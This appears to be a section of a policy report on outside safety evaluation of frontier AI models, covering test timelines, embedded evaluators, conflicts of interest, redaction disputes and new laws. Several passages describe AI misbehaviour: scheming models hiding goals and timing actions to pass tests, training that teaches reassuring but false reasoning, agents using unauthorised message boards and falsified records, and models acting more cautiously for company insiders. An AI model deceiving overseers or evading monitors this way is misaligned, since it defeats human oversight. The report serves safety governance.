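Deep access is of limited use to a team that has only a few days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The list is secondhand. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The figures below come from developers' system cards and METR's reports, as quoted in the post.

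| Model | Release | Tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
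| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted the European code's 20 business days. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest, since METR received its first version four weeks before the release. The list covers only disclosed times, so it may not be typical. Some windows were also longer than the testing done in them. The American centre's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

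A short deadline can keep an evaluator from reaching any result. Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's launch and a second version two days after that. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. With a larger pool of evaluators, another team might have had a suitable test ready.

Evaluators could get more time if they did not have to fit their work between the end of training and the launch. METR's risk report was not tied to a launch, and METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misaligned AI than assessing each model on release.

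### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) sets out in full the July proposal for outsiders to start testing models earlier, partway through training. They would also examine the data and decisions behind post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities.

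Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass every test of the finished version only if it times its actions well enough to avoid doing anything flagrant while its developer can still catch it, and its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to work out what it would do in other situations. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. For example, it might write openly about gaming its training, and later training might remove the writing but leave the goal. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to spot earlier, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

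The proposal has three levels, which could involve different evaluators.

| Level | What outsiders examine | What they might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Versions of the model saved during training, with their raw reasoning | A tendency that appears partway through and then disappears from view |
| Data inspections | Training examples, practice tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training repeatedly rewarded the bad behaviour |
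| Process reviews | A log of the problems staff noticed and the changes they made | Whether staff removed the warning signs without removing the cause |

A process review is the least familiar of these. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and train it on some nicer examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it twenty times may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning whatever its goals are. Someone who tested only the final model would see the reassuring reasoning but wouldn't know about the corrections.

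Developers have good reason to hesitate, because their post-training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Limits on outgoing data can protect information that is valuable only in bulk, but they can't stop an evaluator from remembering a clever training method, which may take only two sentences to describe. Apollo would rely on non-disclosure agreements for such secrets. It suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two consecutive versions of a model that behave differently.

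Deep access also poses a circular problem, because developers won't want to reveal so much until evaluators have a proven method, and evaluators can't develop the method without seeing real training runs. Apollo thinks developers can start at once with the checkpoint tests they run themselves. It hopes to do some of this work, but acknowledges that developers know their own training far better than outsiders do. It also doubts that developers would get much help with ordinary debugging in return.

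The strongest practical point in its favour is that outsiders could assess a training run while it was still going on, which could avoid delaying the model's release. Tests of a finished model can delay release, which gives developers a reason to keep them short.

In September, Apollo Research argued that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The facts support this. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Its agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training for about two months before the attack. An outsider inspecting that training might have noticed the boards in May, but might also have missed them, since the first scan for deception by Wijk and colleagues did not detect the falsified records.

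## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

An outside team can inspect a developer's training runs or test its unreleased models only if the developer agrees. This lets the developer influence the findings without reducing the number of evaluators. Suppose ten honest evaluators would rate a model's risk from 1 through 10, each giving a different whole number. If three are drawn at random, their ratings will average 5.5 over many draws. If the developer reads their earlier work and invites the three least worried, the average is 2. Readers get three honest outside reports in both cases.

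### The offers of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI each offered to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea.

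Evaluators answered on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The evaluation nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which has twelve member organisations, including METR and AVERI. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the count on Transluce's *Governance* page is now over 200.

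The forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists further conditions: the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as an internal assessor, direct contact with the board, and protection from retaliation.

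On the same day, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This seems to break the forum's condition about other business.

### Choosing the evaluators

A company can bias research just by choosing whom to fund. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. The funding helps those researchers publish and win promotion, so their views gain influence. As evidence of bias in funded research, they cite drug trials, where industry-funded studies tend to report higher effectiveness, and tobacco-funded scientists, who were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. These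 comparisons can't show how much of the bias comes from selection, because the money may also have changed some researchers' views.

Honest evaluators can reach very different results because of small differences in method. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1 (a p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect). A later study with outside academics estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the many outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the team called the effect not significant. That correction is good practice, but the corrected result would still have passed the looser test Meta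 used for benefits.

So far, the AI companies have picked some evaluators that criticise them. In May, METR (2026) found in a review that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and question framing. Five months later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

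OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) calls all four good picks but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

Having several evaluators, as the forum proposes, makes it harder to hide a disagreement between them. But a developer that picks all of them can still pick ones who agree. To prevent that, the evaluators would have to be chosen by someone else, such as the universities and nonprofits in the 2024 safe harbour proposal, or a regulator drawing names from an approved list.

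### Paying them

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens. AVERI also takes no money from companies, but SecureBio accepts some. Accenture has the most conventional arrangement, because its client pays it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When announcing this investment, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet. A month later, it said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator funded directly by its client seems unlikely to meet that standard unless its work for that client is a negligible part of its business.

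Charitable funding also creates conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Some of its donors made their money in technology. If a donor also owns shares in an AI company, an unfavourable evaluation could cost that donor far more than the grant. Donors have less influence than paying clients because donors rarely see drafts, but readers can't judge that influence unless evaluators disclose it.

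One proposal would let companies pay for evaluators but not select them. The best test of that idea involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

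The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor. Smoke is also much easier to measure again than a model's hidden objectives. Still, the plants paid for their audits before the change and could not easily buy a good result after it. AI companies could set up a similar pool without waiting for a law, and cost shouldn't stop them, since Anthropic's commitment alone is at least $200 million a year.

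### The fight over editing

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, several weeks after their public promises, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

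Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that firms new to the work needed its approval for their reports until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cut confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

The companies have secrets worth protecting, including training methods that an embedded evaluator could remember and pass to a rival. Anthropic adds that some safety information would help malicious actors, so publishing everything could cause the harm that evaluations are supposed to prevent. A leak that helped competitors build stronger models faster would also be bad for safety.

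Evaluators can reduce the risk. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. But METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had also been attacked. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses.

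The same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new method lets a company improve its models twice as fast, its competitors would want to know about it, and so would anyone worried about losing control of AI. Reuters' sources said this leads to arguments and redactions.

Terms have changed quickly, as METR's and Apollo's agreements show.

| Work | What the company could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
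|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, published in May | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave the project silently | Any redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, published on 20 October under older terms | Veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
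| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

A veto is the most damaging of these powers because readers can't tell when it has been used. Suppose evaluators write 30 reviews, 10 of them unfavourable, and companies veto five of those 10. Readers would see 25 reviews, a fifth of them unfavourable instead of a third, and would have no reason to think any were missing. Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review and that they expected different terms in future.

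Redactions can damage an evaluation nearly as much as a veto. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence, so other experts might have read it differently.

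In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies should publish their evidence about risk so that others can debate it. Cotra considers this more important for AI than for an older field. An accountant can certify that a company followed known rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Readers given only a verdict would therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement, with no agreed standard for assessing it.

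Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic could redact the review.

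OpenAI's agreements are stricter about what Apollo learns from talking to employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz also argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get selected models and records rather than the access an employee has. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

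By late November, the companies had conceded that evaluators could publish unfavourable conclusions and tell readers about important redactions. But they had kept the power to decide which evidence counts as confidential, and nobody outside a company can check those decisions. The concessions still fall short of the full editorial control the forum demanded.

Publishing evaluators' findings also achieves little if the company ignores them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

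### One company at a time

To protect their secrets, the companies discussed having staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but would also hear every question the evaluator asked an employee. Reuters does not say whether the second measure would apply to individuals or to whole organisations, and its effect depends on which.

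Evaluators could fairly easily comply with a ban on individuals working with more than one lab. METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, though it would need to hire more people with scarce skills, and the two teams could not share what they learned.

A ban on organisations would greatly reduce outside testing, because few organisations do it. In the Future of Life Institute's list of outside testers, 12 organisations filled 17 places across four companies' flagship models. If each organisation had to choose one company, there would be at most 12 places, and the average would fall from 4.25 per company to 3. Apollo, the deception specialist, tested three of the four models and would have to drop two. Anthropic's only named tester was Britain's AI Security Institute, so Anthropic would have had none if the institute had chosen OpenAI. OpenAI could have gone from five testers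 to one, because all of its testers except CAISI also worked on another company's model. Most of these evaluators were not embedded, so these figures show how few specialists there are rather than forecast what a ban would do.

The ban would also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they assess. An evaluator that works with four companies can offend one and still have the other three, but an evaluator limited to one company has far more to lose from an unfavourable report. METR's industry-wide assessment of rogue deployments drew on private information from four companies, so no single organisation could repeat it under the ban.

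The companies do not seem to have banned whole evaluation organisations from working with rivals, since METR began its embedded work at Anthropic in October and signed with OpenAI in November. Requiring individual evaluators to wait a few months before moving to a rival would protect recent secrets and be much less restrictive than such a ban. The companies already run a similar risk with their own engineers, who can leave for a competitor whenever they like.

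### A small social circle

Evaluators and developers often know each other well. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Bak-Coleman adds that a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation in the same circle, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

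These ties could bias a finding without anyone intending it. Former colleagues may give each other the benefit of the doubt, and an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. People who have read the same essays and worked in the same offices may also share blind spots. No one has measured how much these ties have changed AI evaluations.

The forum published a standard for such conflicts, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and comes with a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through it looking for gaps and found plenty:

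- The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are soft.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Nothing stops a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

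Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented founder who gives his shares to his sister and leaves the company. He then sets up an evaluation organisation with money from a charity run by their father, who invested in the company. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

The forum could easily close most of these gaps by asking evaluators to declare job offers, past consulting and relatives' shares, and by keeping anyone with a serious conflict off the team. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations clearly captured. That seems inconsistent with METR's published criticism of Anthropic, though critics could reply that METR might have been harsher if it had fewer ties.

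The shortage of experts explains why evaluators have ties to AI companies, but it doesn't make those ties harmless. AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because somebody who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for. The investigators at OpenAI had to notice for themselves that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

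Evaluators from outside the AI safety community can also have conflicts of interest. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies and are looking at ordinary businesses instead. Accenture has few ties to the safety movement but does a lot of business with Anthropic, while METR takes no money from Anthropic but belongs to the same social circles. A mixed team might catch more than either alone, because the two have different reasons to go easy on the company and each could notice when the other did.

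### Needing to be invited back

METR has been unusually frank about what it does to keep its access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR offered the four companies a silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

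Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. But METR might have pushed harder on redactions if it had not needed to work with the companies again, and an evaluator with less integrity would not have told anyone. One reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

There is little evidence that developers have retaliated against evaluators. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, and OpenAI invited METR back after the Hugging Face investigation. But Anthropic left the AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 after the institute had found that Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research. There is no public evidence that the finding caused the omission, but an evaluator may still wonder about it when deciding how bluntly to write the next report.

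Disclosure doesn't solve this, because the pressure on evaluators comes from the company's future decision about whether to keep them. Multi-year contracts would help, as would requiring companies to give public reasons for dropping an evaluator. A guaranteed right of access would help most.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

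The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can want its staff to speak to an evaluator and still object to how someone shared a particular document. Outsiders have seen neither the messages nor the policies, so they can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid with METR.

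The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had chilled open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less to the next team from METR or Apollo. The evaluators would still have formal access, but their report might not show what employees hadn't told them. The forum's condition against retaliation, as The News International describes it, protects evaluators, but it would also need to cover the employees who speak to them.

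### How financial auditors handle the same conflicts

Listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and in the United States their managers used to have much more say over which firm did the audit. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron's fraud came to light, Andersen collapsed, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Companies still pay, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and oversees its work. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years, and the firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.

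Researchers disagree about how much the extra fees mattered. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Perhaps money affects auditors' small judgements more than their major ones. If the same is true of AI evaluators, published criticism of a client is weak evidence that the evaluator also resisted pressure over redactions and wording.

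Auditing also shows that independence rules can limit a company's choice of auditor. Andersen's collapse reduced the five biggest audit firms to four. *Audits of Public Companies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2008) found that those four audited 98% of the largest American public companies. Of the large companies surveyed, 82% thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from. One reason is that a company can't hire its consulting firm as its auditor. AI companies may have a similarly limited choice of evaluators if they buy other services from the few organisations able to evaluate them.

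Big audit firms audit direct competitors. PwC has audited both JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America for years, relying on professional confidentiality to protect each bank's secrets. With only four large firms, limiting each auditor to one bank would be unworkable, and AI has a similar shortage of specialists.

A listed American company that changes its auditor must also announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the old auditor must say whether it agrees with the company's statement. By contrast, any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

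## Laws and agreements that decide who must be let in

American law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor, and frontier AI developers are only beginning to face similar duties. A rule can require a developer to admit more evaluators, to give deeper access to the ones it already admits, or only to hire an auditor of its choice. Under every rule in this table that requires outsiders, the developer chooses them.

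| Rule or agreement | Outsiders the developer must admit | Access owed | What the public sees | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access to the model, including its internals where appropriate | A summary of the developer's risk report, where necessary | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code, after release | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators | Free use of the best version on sale and of the one with the fewest safeguards | Whatever the evaluators publish | Enforcement from August 2026 |
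| California's SB 53 | None | None | The developer's account of how it uses outside assessors | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | The developer's account of how it uses outside assessors | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | One auditor a year | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A high-level summary of the audit | Audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | One auditor or evaluator | No stated level | No stated requirement | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

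### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Every signatory must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, and loss of human control. Signing is optional, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they meet the law.

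Signatories agree to test a new model themselves and to have independent external evaluators test it too. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. A small team that depends on one developer's fees would not meet this definition, while a large consulting firm that earned the same fees might.

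A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process. The new model must not pose a materially different danger or score higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk. The developer runs those benchmarks itself. Mythos Preview could hardly have qualified, since it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. A developer might, however, use this exemption for a series of small updates.

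The developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen fairly often because so few organisations can do the work. A public call would at least let unknown teams apply, which private arrangements like METR's don't.

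The depth of access the code requires depends on the word "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice. Under its glossary, access can be appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. But the glossary defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best. If none of them lets outsiders see gradients, withholding gradients can count as best practice.

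The code requires broader access once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish the criteria for judging applications. A researcher with a good test but no contacts at a developer would then have a way to apply for access. Judging by Anthropic's four application programmes, developers have not yet created one.

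These evaluators also get something close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. Developers may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing would be exceptionally dangerous. These terms are much better than Anthropic's own promise, which excludes people who test its models.

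This is the only adopted rule that could both increase the number of evaluators and give them deeper access. However, the developer decides how many evaluators are adequate, and the number can differ between versions of a model. A company could give fifty evaluators access to the ordinary model and two access to the version without safeguards.

### Three American states

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* contrasts this duty to describe their practices with the audit that Illinois requires. A developer that uses no outside assessors can comply with the California and New York laws by describing very little. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so neither law adds evaluators.

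Illinois goes further for companies that build frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A model trained with fewer operations falls outside that definition however capable it is, and better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

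From 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations under the law and has internal controls to ensure that it does. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, but it might cover an arrangement like Accenture's joint investment with Anthropic.

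Auditors get good access to documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, along with anything else reasonably necessary. An auditor could therefore compare a company's public account of its risks with the private one, as METR did at Anthropic, and the company could not refuse.

The public would learn much less, because the developer has to publish only a high-level summary within 30 days. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by amending the bill to clarify who could do the audits and how to protect proprietary information. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers.

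The bigger limitation is that the auditor has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, as Latham & Watkins describe it. Suppose a company's framework promises an annual hacking test, but the test is too easy to reveal anything. An auditor who finds that staff ran it on schedule can report compliance without ever prompting the model. The audit could still usefully catch a company that breaks its promises, but it adds someone who inspects the company's records more than someone who tests its models.

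Illinois may help testers more through a smaller clause. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that a developer's transparency report must state how much third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Readers could then compare reports and ask why a developer dropped an evaluator between versions, as Anthropic did with Britain's AI Security Institute.

The sponsors of the three laws don't think the laws are enough. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was likely to advance faster than government could act. They asked the companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify. To verify it, the third parties would need to see training runs, which none of the three laws explicitly requires a developer to show anyone.

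### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

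Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on time could therefore start a month before the company has standards to check.

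The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord fails to address such conflicts of interest. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. One company could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow check by a firm that helped design the controls.

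Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them. But the criticism doesn't depend on Desai's motives, since the embedded evaluators' disputes over editing and pay show how much these definitions matter.

The accord may not add any new evaluators at the companies that outsiders already know best. Anthropic already works with Accenture and METR, and OpenAI with METR and Apollo. The terms that Mascellino and Stan report would not stop either company from naming one of its current evaluators as its auditor. The accord could make more difference at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Future of Life Institute's index listed no outside tester for xAI's flagship model, so even an undemanding audit would be new there.

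### Washington as an evaluator

The federal government tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, which the administration announced on 5 May, according to EY, the accounting firm. Officials finished a framework for these reviews by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether the framework would be published. Without the text, a developer that wasn't briefed couldn't know what it would be volunteering for, and other evaluators couldn't tell what the government was checking.

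Three proposals in Congress would make this voluntary cooperation mandatory, though none had passed by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would continue.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
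|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

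All three would give at least one evaluator a standing that doesn't depend on a developer's invitation. Their effect on other evaluators is harder to predict. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer might invite more outsiders to strengthen its application, or stop inviting them if only the regulator's tests counted. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act covers models' unintended actions against third parties. It could increase private demand for testing, because a company that expects to be sued will want evidence that it took care.

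The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the deepest access. Government evaluators would have desks inside a company and could ask its engineers what a test result means. This matters because auditors mainly need access to people. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

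Working alongside a company's staff can make evaluators less independent. In comments on Anthropic's plan for private evaluators, Chiodo warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Civil servants would at least not depend on the company for pay or renewed access, though they might hope for a job there.

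A model may also behave differently for insiders. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. An evaluator who tests from a company account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would begin after the Illinois audits.

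### How much an audit shows

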